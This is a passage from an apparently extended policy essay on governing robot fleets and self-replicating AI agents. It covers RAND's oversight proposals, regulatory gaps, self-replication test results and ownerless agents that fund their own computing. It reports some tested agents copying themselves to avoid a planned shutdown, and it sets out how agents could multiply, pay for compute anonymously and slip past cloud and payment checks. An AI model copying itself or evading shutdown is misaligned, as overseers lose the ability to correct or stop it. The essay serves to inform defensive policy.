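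A humanoid also needs precision reducers, gearboxes that let a small motor move a heavy limb. Denain and Rivière calculate that current world output would supply only about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if all of it went to humanoids. They expect suppliers to increase output tenfold or more within a few years if demand surges, so gearbox supply would not remain a control point for long. Simple single-motion machines might need few of these gearboxes anyway.

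Most minerals are too common to control. Iron and aluminium are plentiful, and aluminium can replace copper in much electrical equipment. Dysprosium is a better candidate for control. Manufacturers add this rare metal to powerful motor magnets to keep them working at high temperatures, and it comes mainly from southern China and Myanmar. Motors can use other magnets, but *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that the common ferrite kind is about a tenth as strong, measured by stored energy.

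China would therefore have the most control over dysprosium. It also has a significant share of the world's capacity to make several humanoid robot components, according to McKinsey's *China's humanoid robot edge*. Like SpaceX on the Moon, China could be both the supplier expected to refuse and one of the largest builders.

Binder doubts that restraint would last under any arrangement. In an economy that doubles yearly, a country with a two-year head start has four times the production of its rival, and he expects some government would always accept the robots. His argument is strongest for factories that could be built almost anywhere with local steel and power, and weaker for those that need advanced chips, because a country willing to accept the robots would still have to find a chip supplier.

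## RAND's proposal for institutions to oversee millions of robots

Large numbers of robots could become hard to control even if people build every one of them. In *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, written for the American research organisation RAND, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) examine this problem for robots such as driverless cars, drones, household machines and humanoids, rather than self-replication itself. They want governments to start building institutions now to oversee these machines.

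### One software update

Robots of the same model usually run the same software, so one flaw or one malicious update can affect them all. Vermeer and colleagues warn that millions of robots may be "a software update away from embodying AI-enabled adversaries". They worry most about combining such robots with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. An attacker could then give an order without steering each robot, because each could work out how to carry it out.

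In the worst case Vermeer and colleagues describe, a hostile state or an AI that has escaped control attacks the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach. Robots carry explosives to fuel tanks while driverless vehicles and trains block the roads and railways. About a million people live or work nearby, and the ports handle a third of US container shipping. Vermeer and colleagues add that the officials responsible for preventing such an attack would be vastly outnumbered by the robots. Their chart exaggerates this somewhat because it compares robots worldwide with the US federal workforce.

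Smaller takeovers have already happened. K&L Gates' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) describes a flaw that let outsiders access the cameras and microphones of thousands of home robots, and an attack on Unitree robots in which a hijacked robot could search for others nearby. Such an attack might spread by itself. The malicious software would replicate even though the robots would not, and its copies could multiply much faster than any factory could build robots.

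### Safe design, security and law

Vermeer and colleagues arrange their safeguards as a three-level pyramid. Safe design is at the bottom. A robot should work safely around people, lose its abilities gradually when something breaks, and go somewhere harmless to wait for repair. The middle level is security, including protection against hackers and people who tamper with the robot or attach dangerous equipment to it. The top level is law, including manufacturer liability, compulsory standards and outright bans.

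Each level addresses failures that the levels below it cannot prevent. A well-designed robot can still be vulnerable to hackers, and the owner of a secure robot can still misuse it. Vermeer and colleagues expect only responsible companies to attend to the lower levels willingly, so the law also has to make careless manufacturers do so. That requires someone to write and enforce the standards.

### Equipment for watching and stopping robots

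Five of the measures they suggest would amount to monitoring infrastructure or a means of control.

**Status beacons.** Each robot would broadcast its location and condition to nearby people, robots and authorised overseers. An overseer could then spot a robot that was in the wrong place or had stopped transmitting. According to *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025), American drones must already broadcast their identity, location and altitude. But a hijacker could make a robot report that nothing is wrong, unless the beacon runs on separate hardware. The signal could also help a thief find the robot. Because its range is short, using it to count a country's robots would require a large network of receivers.

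A refinery or an airport would use a keep-away transmitter to signal robots to stay at a distance. An overseer could close off an area this way without contacting every robot's owner. Someone with a fake transmitter could also close off an area, perhaps to keep rescue robots away from a fire. A hijacked robot might ignore the real signal, so the receiver would need to be able to stop the motors directly.

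**An override channel.** Vermeer and colleagues would ban most wireless connections to mobile robots but keep an encrypted channel for authorised human controllers. A controller could steer a faulty or hijacked robot away from danger, much as air traffic controllers direct pilots. Unlike a pilot, though, a robot would have to obey a mistaken instruction. Anyone who stole the channel's keys could also command every robot that used it, a weakness shared by the broadcast transmitters proposed for molecular factories. Using separate keys for each manufacturer and region would limit the damage, as would restricting the channel to a few commands, such as "stop" and "move away".

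The channel would also need enough staff. If a million robots failed at once and each needed two minutes of a controller's attention, a thousand controllers working without a break would need about 33 hours to deal with them all.

**Safe shutdown.** A failing robot would first avoid people, then avoid critical infrastructure, and then go to a safe place to wait. A drone with nowhere to land would crash where it would do the least harm. This would let an overseer withdraw a dangerous model without causing thousands of accidents. But once hospitals and ports depend on robots, an attacker could disrupt them by sending a false shutdown signal.

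Shutting down many robots can cause trouble even without an attacker. Lina Moe and Clinton Andrews describe an example in *Make Room for Robots*, published in Issues in Science and Technology. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco. Waymo's driverless taxis correctly treated the dead traffic lights as four-way stops, but they also sent requests for remote staff to confirm their decisions. The staff could not keep up, and the taxis stopped in the road and got in the way of emergency crews. There were nearly 1,600 stoppages, and people had to retrieve 64 taxis in person. One emergency dispatcher who called Waymo spent almost an hour on hold. Each taxi had behaved cautiously, so a test of one taxi could easily have missed the problem, and regulators would have to test shutdown rules on whole fleets.

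Robots would accept new software only while parked and plugged into an authorised charging station. No update could arrive during a task, and a hacker could not send one by radio. An overseer could use the stations to check which version each robot was running. But the stations would pass on a malicious update if it came from the manufacturer, or from someone who had broken into the manufacturer's systems. If every robot charged daily, the update would reach all of them within a day.

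The stations could reduce this danger by releasing updates gradually. If they gave each new version to 1 per cent of robots for the first week, a bad update to a fleet of a million would affect 10,000 robots before anyone had to decide whether to continue the rollout. However, the other 990,000 would wait a week for urgent security repairs.

### Limiting what robots can do

Vermeer and colleagues also suggest keeping AGI out of the software that controls mobile robots. The robots would use narrower AI to navigate and do their jobs, and no AGI could write or install their software without human approval. Distinguishing narrower AI from AGI would be hard, because some home robots already run general-purpose models that respond to spoken requests.

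Governments could also ban fully autonomous operations that manufacture, assemble and deliver hazardous materials, if the benefits do not justify the extreme risks. The ban would apply only if machines did everything, so a robotic chemical plant that handed its products to a human driver would be legal. The driver might notice something wrong, but a person who only pressed a button to approve each shipment would add little safety. Vermeer and colleagues expect some companies to comply with the wording of a ban while evading its purpose.

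RAND's more general rule is least functionality, a principle from computer security. A robot should have only the hardware and software its job requires, and a manufacturer that wants to add more should have to justify it to a regulator. A robot that only vacuums floors does not need hands, and someone who hijacks it can do much less harm than with a humanoid.

This rule conflicts with the main selling point of humanoids, which is that one machine can do many jobs. It would favour the specialised production lines that Drexler prefers. The rule is harder to apply to computing power. A robot with a small onboard computer cannot run a powerful AI model, but it may depend on a remote computer, and that connection gives hackers a way in. Limits on computing would therefore work best together with the restrictions on wireless connections, but some useful robots could not operate under both.

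Vermeer and colleagues would also set different rules for different places. They would usually allow robot vacuum cleaners in homes and offices but ban them from military command centres and the Oval Office. They would ban the sale of armed AGI robots for any civilian use.

### Inspecting models instead of machines

Vermeer and colleagues admit that audits and inspections may be difficult to scale to millions of robots. Suppose an inspector can examine five robots a day, or 1,200 a year. Checking a million robots once a year would take about 830 inspectors, which a large country could afford. If the robots received new software every month and had to be checked again each time, the country would need 10,000 inspectors.

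Certifying each model once would take much less work than certifying every robot. According to Biometric Update's *China creates digital ID for humanoid robots*, a Chinese register covers more than 28,000 robots of 200 models, or about 140 robots per model. Inspectors who tested one robot of each model would need to test only about 1 in 140 robots, but they would miss any robot that its owner had modified.

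Software updates make it hard to certify a robot model only once. Ingold (2026), in *The Robot in Your Living Room Has No Rulebook*, suggests borrowing a method from the US Food and Drug Administration, which lets makers of medical software get advance approval for categories of changes. Minor updates could then go out immediately, and the regulator could concentrate on those that gave a robot new abilities. The regulator would still have to trust manufacturers to put each update in the right category, or check a sample.

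### Whether the institutions must come first

Vermeer and colleagues argue that governments should act while designs are still easy and cheap to change, because they think it will probably be too late once the technology has arrived. Their case is strongest for hardware, because a software update cannot add a separate beacon or a receiver that cuts power to the motors. Robots sold without these parts may never have them. If production of humanoids kept doubling every six months for two more years, 15 out of every 16 humanoids ever made would date from those two years, and a standard adopted at the end would come too late for all of those.

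The case for creating a new agency now is weaker. Vermeer and colleagues acknowledge that experts disagree about when AGI will arrive, and an agency created too early might write detailed rules for the wrong machines. A standards body could set the hardware requirements without waiting for a new regulator.

RAND's proposal cites three American aviation bodies as precedents, though it calls the comparison imperfect: the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the National Transportation Safety Board and the Transportation Security Administration. The comparison counts against the proposal's claim about timing, because Congress set up what became the FAA in 1958, after several fatal mid-air collisions, and the security agency in 2001, after the September 11 attacks. Aviation became very safe, but its institutions came after the technology and often after a disaster.

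Aircraft are also easier to regulate than household robots. They are expensive, they operate from known airfields, and trained people fly and maintain them, whereas anyone can order a humanoid from Unitree for $4,900. The most useful lesson from aviation may be to separate regulation from accident investigation. The FAA writes the rules and certifies aircraft, while the National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents and can criticise the FAA. A separate investigator would be just as useful for robots, because a regulator that had approved a faulty update would have a reason to play down its mistake.

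Ingold prefers the FAA's drone rules as a model. They impose more requirements as the risk increases, and they came early enough for a commercial industry to grow under them. He thinks starting early with robots could shorten the five to seven years that new rules usually take to settle. But the FAA already controlled the airspace drones fly in, and no federal agency has comparable authority over robots in people's homes.

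### One agency or many

The legal scholar Ryan Calo proposed a Federal Robotics Commission in 2014. Mannes weighs that idea against several alternatives in *Institutional Options for Robot Governance*. A government usually cannot merge all the agencies involved in a complex problem, and those it does merge keep their other duties. The Coast Guard, for example, still had duties besides preventing terrorism after it joined the Department of Homeland Security in a reorganisation meant for that purpose. Having a committee coordinate separate agencies avoids this problem, but it is slow, requires attention from senior officials, and can leave nobody clearly responsible.

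If a robot fleet were hijacked, there would be no time for a committee to decide how to respond. One body should therefore have the power to halt a fleet in an emergency, even if other agencies continue their ordinary work on product safety, privacy and workplaces.

Moe and Andrews doubt that cities need new robot laws for most purposes. They compare a single policy for all robots to one policy covering forklifts, bicycles and lorries. They propose that officials consider where a robot operates, whom it meets and what infrastructure it depends on, and then apply existing rules. Product safety and liability law covers a robot vacuum cleaner, while a delivery robot on a pavement falls under disability access rules and needs the kind of permit that a food cart does. Los Angeles already sets speed limits and weight caps for delivery robots and requires operators to share data.

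Moe and Andrews also recommend steps that cities can take without new powers. A city could require incident reports in its contracts with robot operators, publish a register of authorised robots, and name one official as the contact for emergencies. These steps would cost little, and no such register exists for 3D printers. But the register would cover only robots whose operators need the city's permission, and would miss those that people keep at home.

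They concede that traffic law does not address cases where hundreds of vehicles with the same software fail together, as happened in San Francisco. For large fleets, they suggest backup requirements like those for telephone companies, minimum numbers of remote staff, and perhaps extra permits above a certain fleet size. Existing rules may be enough for one delivery robot but not for ten thousand that fail at once, which is the kind of failure that worries Vermeer and colleagues.

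### Gaps in the existing rules

Perlo and colleagues reviewed US, EU and UK laws that apply to robots able to sense, reason and act in the physical world. They found gaps even in the rules for individual robots.

One gap is in certification. A general-purpose robot might work in a kitchen, a school or a shop, whereas cars mostly stay on roads. The EU's 2023 Machinery Regulation bars machines from acting outside their "defined task and movement space". This rule resembles least functionality and is hard to apply to a humanoid meant to do whatever its owner asks. Perlo and colleagues also doubt that laboratories that usually test materials and locks can judge the safety of such a robot. Few standard tests of robot behaviour exist, and it is unclear which regulator should require them.

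Monitoring after sale is another weak point. The Machinery Regulation requires records of safety-related decisions to be available for a year, while the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to keep records for at least six months. A manufacturer can satisfy both by keeping its records for a year, although Perlo and colleagues call the requirements contradictory. More seriously, the Machinery Regulation requires that people be able to correct a machine at all times but doesn't make clear who should do so or how.

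Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes a designated company, usually the manufacturer or fleet operator, legally responsible while a car drives itself. There is no equivalent for a robot that looks after an elderly person at home. Perlo and colleagues also list as an open question whether a robot should be allowed to build other robots.

In the United States, the Consumer Product Safety Commission is the main regulator for home robots, but its methods are designed for products that change little after they leave the factory. Ingold finds that other agencies have partial authority over privacy and workplace safety, but none has authority over the whole machine. It is unclear which agency should receive a report that a robot behaved unexpectedly. He proposes naming a lead agency or creating a National Robotics Safety Board.

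### What governments have done since

Congress has not created such a board. FedScoop's *House lawmakers lay groundwork to create robotics commission* describes a February 2026 bill to create an 18-member commission. The commission would advise on keeping America ahead in robotics but would not regulate robots. It would close 18 months after its final report.

The biggest change came on 28 July 2026, when the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) added foreign-made mobile robots to a list of equipment that it will not approve for sale. It acted on a finding by security officials that hostile actors could use data from such robots to "remotely commandeer the robots". The ban covers humanoids, robot dogs and vacuum cleaners that weigh more than 4.4 pounds, but not cars, drones or fixed factory arms. It applies only to new models. According to an FCC fact sheet, shops can keep selling models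 the agency has already approved, and purchases by the federal government are unaffected.

The FCC's rules would also have blocked software updates for foreign robots already in American homes, leaving known security holes open. The FCC's *Office of Engineering and Technology Announces Waiver of Prohibitions* (2026) therefore allowed, until at least January 2029, updates that protect consumers or keep the robots working. This is probably the safer choice, but it means foreign manufacturers can still change the software of robots that the government considers a threat.

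Manufacturers can apply to the Department of War for an exemption. Steptoe's *FCC Conditional Approvals For Advanced Robots Show A Path Forward For Manufacturers* reports that the first exemption went to Husqvarna, a Swedish maker of robotic lawn mowers, in September 2026. Applicants must submit a plan to move production to the United States, so the policy protects American industry as well as security. It does not cover American-made robots with the same flaws, and it does not require beacons, safe shutdown or wired updates.

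Other American measures also focus on foreign suppliers. A bill described in Newsmax's *Lawmakers Push Bill to Ban Government Use of Chinese Robots* (2026) would stop federal agencies from buying or operating Chinese ground robots. According to Cleary Gottlieb, the House included a narrower ban for the Defense Department in its annual defence bill. Congress had not passed the final bill by mid-November, according to The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026).

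China has gone further in tracking its own robots. Its industry ministry oversees a scheme that gives every humanoid, before it leaves the factory, a 29-digit code identifying the country, manufacturer, model and individual machine. According to an account cited by Biometric Update, the scheme also collects maintenance records and live data such as battery status and joint wear. A regulator could use this information to count the humanoids, find every unit of a faulty model and perhaps notice a fleet behaving strangely.

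On 2 December 2026, China's MIIT proposed a compulsory ethics standard that would require each humanoid to have a tamper-proof identifier, according to Global Times' *China's MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard*. The standard would also define the responsibilities of developers, manufacturers, operators, regulators and recyclers. A register of these identifiers would be valuable to spies because it could show where the robots are and what they do. If the government later used the same system to send the robots commands, the system would also have the weakness of RAND's override channel.

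## AI agents that can copy themselves and pay for their own computing

An AI agent can multiply with only a copy of its files and a computer to run them, whereas building another robot takes a factory. In tests, some agents have copied themselves. If an agent could also earn enough to rent its computers, it would no longer need an owner, and a government would have no company to order to shut it down. No publicly known agent both copies itself and pays for its own computing without help.

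### Copying in tests

RepliBench, a set of 20 tests from the British government's AI Security Institute, covers four things an agent must do to replicate: obtain a model's weights, obtain computing power, start a copy on it and keep the copy running. In one test the agent has to buy computing from a cloud provider, and in another it has to pass the identity checks that financial services require. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, gives results for 11 of the tests. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time.

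These averages make replication look easier than it is. The models did best at obtaining money and computing, but struggled to start copies on other machines and keep them running. Replication also requires success at every stage, so an agent with an independent 60 per cent chance at each of four stages would complete all four only about 13 per cent of the time. The tests were also simpler than the real tasks. However, they included no model released after October 2025, so the scores are probably too low for the models of late 2026.

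In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), Pan, Dai and colleagues tested the whole process at Fudan University in Shanghai. To succeed, an AI system had to create a running copy of itself, with the same functions, on a machine it already had access to, and the copy had to keep working if the original stopped. Each of 32 systems had ten attempts, and 11 succeeded at least once. One of these had about 14 billion parameters, small enough for a personal computer, and succeeded about one time in ten. A system with 123 billion parameters succeeded seven times in ten.

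A system that succeeds in a tenth of its attempts still has about a 35 per cent chance of failing all ten, so some of the other 21 systems may also have had the ability.

The Fudan team mainly chose models whose weights anyone can download. An agent that relies on a closed model can copy its own program, but the copy still depends on the company's servers and stops working if the company cuts it off. The company is like a supplier of vitamin parts, the components a self-replicating machine needs but cannot make. Nobody has this role when the model is downloadable, because the agent can copy the weights too.

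OpenAI and Google DeepMind had reached more reassuring conclusions. In 2024 and early 2025, they tested their own, stronger models on separate parts of the process and reported that the models could do few of them. Pan and colleagues complained that the companies had not described their scaffolding, the software that prompts a model to plan and connects it to tools, in enough detail for anyone to repeat the tests. A model that fails with one scaffold may succeed with another, so a failed test is weak evidence that a model cannot copy itself.

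According to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*, Anthropic reported in October 2026 that some models could complete the whole process unaided in simplified tests, but models under 30 billion parameters still struggled to finish it.

In most of these tests, researchers told the agent to copy itself. Pan and colleagues also tested a situation where an agent working on another task learned that people meant to shut it down, and in some runs it copied itself without being told to. However, by the end of 2025 the UK AI Security Institute had found no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously. For now, an agent is more likely to replicate because a person wants it to than on its own initiative.

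### Surviving outside a test

A copy made in a test has to run only until the researchers have checked it, but a copy on the open internet would have to keep access to a computer for months, by paying for it or staying hidden on it, and start again elsewhere whenever someone shut it down. At Fudan, the researchers supplied the second machine, and in the basic test nobody tried to stop the agent.

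Size is another obstacle. The weights of a model with 123 billion parameters fill about 246 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, a common format. Security experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* thought that moving hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored company network would probably look suspicious. One considered replication infeasible for a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos because it needs so much computing. The experts worried more about human attackers who use AI.

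That argument is weaker for small models. A model with 14 billion parameters takes up about 28 gigabytes, which would attract much less attention. So far, the models that are easiest to hide have been the worst at copying themselves. But Anthropic warned that this could change by the end of 2026 if small models kept improving at their past rate.

An agent that survived might also adapt. Hintze found that selection improved his small replicating models and fitted them to narrow niches. Some also stopped mutating, which may limit how far such models evolve. An agent could still change its tools and its way of earning money without changing its weights.

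### Rules that name self-copying

The best-known rule comes from the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), produced by a series of meetings called the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Twenty-four Chinese and Western experts signed it in Beijing in March 2024. According to AI Safety in China, they included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice minister of foreign affairs. Under the first of the statement's five red lines, an AI system must not "be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". The rule covers both exact copies and new systems of similar or greater ability.

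The words "be able to" make this a ban on an ability. Read literally, it would prohibit the 11 systems that copied themselves at Fudan, even if they never do so again. The World Economic Forum (2025) instead lists "unauthorized self-replication" as a red line, which bans an act. Testers can check for an ability before a model's release. But an agent that can install software on a server can probably install itself, so a strict ban on the ability would cover many ordinary programming agents.

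A rule against particular acts of copying can still allow useful copying. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a test in which an agent has to spread the work of an AI service across machines. In a real job of that kind, the customer may want the agent to start more copies at busy times. But an overseer can detect a forbidden act only once copying has begun. *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line*, a commentary on an earlier Fudan paper, concludes that there are several possible red lines and that researchers should ask which systems can cross each one.

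The signatories of the Beijing statement wanted governments to register models and training runs above certain thresholds, and to let only countries that passed an international audit sell to global markets. Developers would have to show that their systems would not cross the statement's red lines. A later statement from the same group, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, names each country's domestic authorities as the bodies developers would have to convince. No treaty has followed, and nobody checks compliance with the Beijing statement.

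The European Union comes closest to an official rule. Its *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires companies that sign it to assess and reduce serious risks, including loss of control. One developer's policy, *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), describes this risk as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" and names self-replication as one possible cause. The code sets no fixed limit on copying, so a company that judged its safeguards good enough could release a model that copies itself well.

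The EU's AI Office checks the companies' work. BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that signatories must send the office a report on each model before release, and must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days. Signing is optional, but companies that don't sign must show in another way that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission has had the power since 2 August 2026 to demand information, inspect models and order recalls, though a recall would do little about weights people had already downloaded.

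Many developers also set their own limits. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) counted at least 12 companies with published safety frameworks, more than twice as many as a year earlier. According to Pan and colleagues, OpenAI's framework listed "self-replication with minimal human instruction" as a critical risk, and Google DeepMind and Anthropic tested for similar abilities. Each company usually decides whether its own model has crossed a threshold, and it can also change the threshold. Live in the Future, a small website, reports that Anthropic dropped self-replication from its thresholds in early 2026. If so, the company removed the limit as models were getting close to it.

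American bills in 2026 focused on the largest developers. According to Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026), the AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order leading companies to slow or shut down dangerous models. Companies would have to build the means to do so and report incidents. Its sponsors announced it in July, days after OpenAI disclosed a breach involving two of its own models. A company could carry out such an order on its own servers but could not shut down a copy running elsewhere. MeriTalk reports that Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September. That bill targets systems far more powerful than the small models that copied themselves at Fudan.

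### An agent without an owner

All these rules apply to someone who develops or sells a model. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), co-written by UC Berkeley computer scientist Dawn Song, considers what happens when an agent no longer needs such a person. It defines a self-sovereign agent as a lasting AI system that obtains and spends its own resources and keeps running without continuing human involvement. Such an agent must work without supervision, cover its own costs, move or copy itself between computers, and adapt when conditions change.

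They describe four levels, and each step up removes one way of stopping the agent. At the first, a person pays for everything and can switch the agent off. At the second, the agent earns the money to pay for its computing but still runs on one provider's computer, so the provider can shut it down. At the third, it starts copies with other providers, so shutting down one computer no longer stops all the copies. At the fourth, it also changes its tactics when platforms try to block it.

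An agent reaches the second level when its expected income covers its costs:

E[R] ≥ C

R is the agent's income over some period, such as a week, and C is everything it pays for in that time: running the model, outside tools, storage, payment fees and failed attempts. Qu and colleagues cite one agent that wrote more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. They also cite a developer's figure of about $1 an hour for running one recent model, or $168 for a continuous week. The two figures come from different systems, but together they suggest that an agent doing simple work could already be close to breaking even.

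It is harder for an agent to keep paying for its own computing over time. Most tests of whether agents can earn money give them one isolated task at a time, but an agent supporting itself would also have to find customers, get past platforms that ban automated accounts, and resist people who try to trick it into sending them its money. Existing agents do only part of this. Truth Terminal, a chatbot, manages a social media account and a cryptocurrency wallet, and agents on the site Spore.fun reproduce and compete. Qu and colleagues found that most such agents depend on one source of income, usually the sale of novelty cryptocurrencies.

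### An agent's budget

Suppose an agent earns $60 a day and pays $48 a day for a server. It saves $12 a day. If starting a copy costs $360, it can afford one after

$360 ÷ ($60 − $48) = 30 days.

If every copy does equally well, the number of agents doubles every 30 days. One agent becomes 4,096 in 360 days. Small changes in the daily cost have a large effect:

| Extra cost per day | Daily saving | Time to afford a copy | Agents after 360 days |
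|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $12 | 30 days | 4,096 |
| $3 | $9 | 40 days | 512 |
| $6 | $6 | 60 days | 64 |
| $9 | $3 | 120 days | 8 |
| $12 | $0 | never | 1 |

Adding $12 a day to the cost of the server, an increase of only a quarter, stops growth completely. Any larger increase makes the agent lose money, and it will shut down when its savings run out.

A one-off charge, however large, can slow growth but not stop it while the agent makes a profit every day. Adding $360 to the cost of starting a copy would double the waiting time to 60 days, and a $1,000 deposit would extend it to 113 days.

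Shutting agents down also limits their spread, because, as Qu and colleagues point out, a line of agents lasts only if it starts new copies faster than others take them down. In this example, the population would stay level if providers removed about 2.3 per cent of the agents a day, which would halve their number in each 30-day cycle before they copied themselves. If $6 a day in extra costs lengthened the cycle to 60 days, removing about 1.2 per cent a day would be enough.

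Competition might limit some of this replication. If thousands of agents offered the same service, its price would fall, and agents earning only $48 a day could no longer afford copies. Those that cost the least to run would last longest, and an agent with a $40 server would keep multiplying after its rivals had stopped. A theoretical biologist who writes as alexwasburne compares this with the ecological rule that the species able to reproduce on the smallest supply of a shared resource displaces the others.

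Relying on costs alone is also dangerous, because a charge that stopped honest agents would leave only criminal ones in the market. Under the same budget, an agent that earned $100 a day from fraud could pay the extra $12 and still save $40 a day, enough for a copy every nine days.

### Checking who rents the computers

Every copy needs a computer, so companies that rent out computers are a natural place to look for replicating agents. Cloud providers could verify who their customers are, as banks already must, by asking for an identity document, confirming that a live person is presenting it and recording who is responsible for the account.

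The most obvious version of this rule would cover only large customers. In his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, the AI policy writer Dean Ball argues that nobody should be able to open an anonymous account with access to large-scale computing, though he wants to protect anonymous speech. Such a rule would reveal an agent that needed hundreds of processors, but it could easily miss the agents in the budget example. Together, 4,096 of them would spend almost $200,000 a day on servers. With separate accounts, however, each would look like a small business spending $48 a day. To detect them, a provider would have to connect the accounts through shared payment details, similar software or the order in which they were opened. Competing providers would need to share some of this information, because the agents could use several providers at once.

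Repeated checks would be much more useful than a single check when an account opens. Suppose an opening check rejected nine in ten applications and each rejection cost the agent $40. The agent would fail nine times on average before it succeeded, which would add $360 to the cost of a copy. The population would still grow, doubling every 60 days instead of every 30. A monthly check that caught more than half of the agents before they copied themselves would make the population shrink.

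The fee for a check would matter much less than the chance of refusal. If an employee spent half an hour a month checking each account, at a cost of $30, the agent would pay $1 more a day and wait about 33 days for a copy. A fee high enough to stop growth would be $360 a month, which would also burden every student and small firm renting the same $48 server. Providers could reserve the closest checks for accounts with unusual activity. Qu and colleagues suggest watching for automated patterns in how customers rent new machines.

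Good software alone may not be enough to tell agents from people. Passing identity checks is one of the tasks in RepliBench, and the best models of 2025 did best at obtaining computing and money. Qu and colleagues note that agents can already hire people online for jobs in the physical world, which might include using their own face and name to pass an identity check for the agent. Such a check would deter this only if the person who passed it remained legally responsible for the account.

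Checks that miss some providers could still stop agents from multiplying, provided that those providers are expensive enough. An agent refused by the large providers could move to a small one that does not check its customers. But if that provider charged $60 a day, the agent in the example could pay to keep running without ever being able to afford a copy.

Customer checks do not cover computing that an agent steals. Anthropic's October warning concerned poorly secured household devices, such as internet-connected ovens and television boxes. An agent that took these over would pay no rent and have no account to close. Device makers would have to prevent this spread with better security. Anthropic expected the spread to be slow at first but hard to stop, because there would be no central way to shut it down.

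### Following the money

Payment firms are the other place to check. An agent has trouble opening a bank account because it has no legal identity, so Qu and colleagues expect self-sovereign agents to use cryptocurrency. Anyone with the secret key to a cryptocurrency wallet can spend its contents, and nobody can disable the wallet itself. Some cloud providers and some companies that sell access to AI models already accept cryptocurrency.

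The technology industry is making it easier for AI agents to pay for their own computing, for ordinary commercial reasons. AI Central's *Payment Required* describes x402, a standard for payments between machines. A website replies to an agent's request with a price, and the agent sends the money, usually in a digital currency tied to the dollar, and repeats the request. The agent doesn't need an account. Amazon's cloud business, the internet company Cloudflare and Anthropic belong to the foundation that runs the standard. The seller may know nothing about the buyer except a wallet address, and AI Central notes that nobody has worked out how to charge European sales tax when that happens.

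Buying a web page this way is harmless, but renting a server could let an agent run a copy of itself. A sensible rule could allow anonymous payments for small purchases and require a verified customer for anything that can run an AI model. Currency issuers could also help. Circle, which issues the dollar-linked currency typically used for x402 payments, can block a wallet from spending it. An agent could switch to another currency, but it would then have to find providers that accepted it, probably at a higher price.

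How the agents divide their earnings would affect an investigation. Qu and colleagues describe three arrangements. All the copies might share one wallet with the developer, each might have its own wallet and pay the developer a share, or each might keep everything it earns. They expect the first two to appear early because the developer profits from them. Investigators could then trace the money to a person and hold them responsible. If every copy kept its own earnings, investigators would have to find and freeze each wallet separately.

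Qu and colleagues also discuss giving such agents a limited legal identity, so that a court could fine them or require them to carry insurance or post a bond. A bond would slow copying by raising the cost of starting an agent, and would provide some money for victims. But developers could use the agent's legal identity to blame it for harm they had caused. To prevent this, Qu and colleagues would also hold people liable if they help launch an agent or profit from it, especially if they left out required safeguards.

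### Whether to live with them

Ball thinks that self-sovereign agents are inevitable. Companies will keep improving the abilities these agents need, such as working for long periods and handling money, because customers want them. Training might make one company's models less likely to escape, but nobody can impose that training on every developer. Ball has also met several people, some of them wealthy, who told him that they planned to release such agents as performance art or because they believed that software could never be unsafe.

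He calls for defence and coexistence. Authorities would freeze the money of criminal agents and shut them out of legitimate business, while lawful ones could work and trade. He would normally bar agents that have no responsible human from buying property or operating heavy machinery. All of this depends on agent IDs, which would let others tell agents apart and find out whether a person is responsible for each one.

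Ball argues that a complete ban would push agents towards crime, much as the war on drugs made the drug trade worse. The budget example partly supports him. If an agent can earn $60 a day lawfully or $100 a day from fraud, a ban removes only the lawful option.

The comparison with drugs has a weakness, though. The drug trade survives because customers want drugs, but someone paying for a logo or software has no particular reason to want it from an agent without an owner, since a person or a company's agent could do the same job. A ban might therefore remove most of the lawful demand without creating much of a black market. Fraud would remain, because its victims are not willing customers, but police and payment firms would have to fight it under either policy.

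Coexistence also carries a risk, because agents can spend lawful income on copies. In the budget example, a well-behaved agent with $12 a day to spare still has more than 4,000 successors within a year if prices hold. Many of them might be harmless, but their numbers would make rogue agents harder to find, and a change in the market or a faulty update could make honest agents dishonest. Qu and colleagues warn that even an agent built for a good purpose might drift into illegal work if that paid better. They consider safety training useful but insufficient to prevent this.

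Supporters of prevention also reject the word "inevitable". One reader of Ball's essay found it outrageous that people at AI companies keep calling the outcome inevitable, as though only someone else could make them stop. Qu and colleagues, who largely share Ball's expectation, say that central control would affect "prevalence, not existence". Prevalence matters a great deal to a government, because a policy that cannot prevent the first agent may still prevent the next 4,000. One agent that barely covers its computing costs is a nuisance, but one that doubles monthly could become a crisis within two years.

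The two sides also differ over models that anyone can download. Ball suggests the world may need more of them, so that people can defend themselves with their own AI. But the models that copied themselves at Fudan were also of this kind, and no company can withdraw such models.

Both policies require much of the same practical work. Cloud providers would have to verify who their customers are, and payment firms would need a way to freeze an agent's funds. The policies differ mainly over an agent that breaks no law and has no owner. Ball would let it trade, but he admits that the identification system this requires is far from ready. Until that system exists, a cloud provider cannot tell a lawful ownerless agent from a criminal one, and refusing both is the safer choice.

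## Identity and registration systems for AI agents

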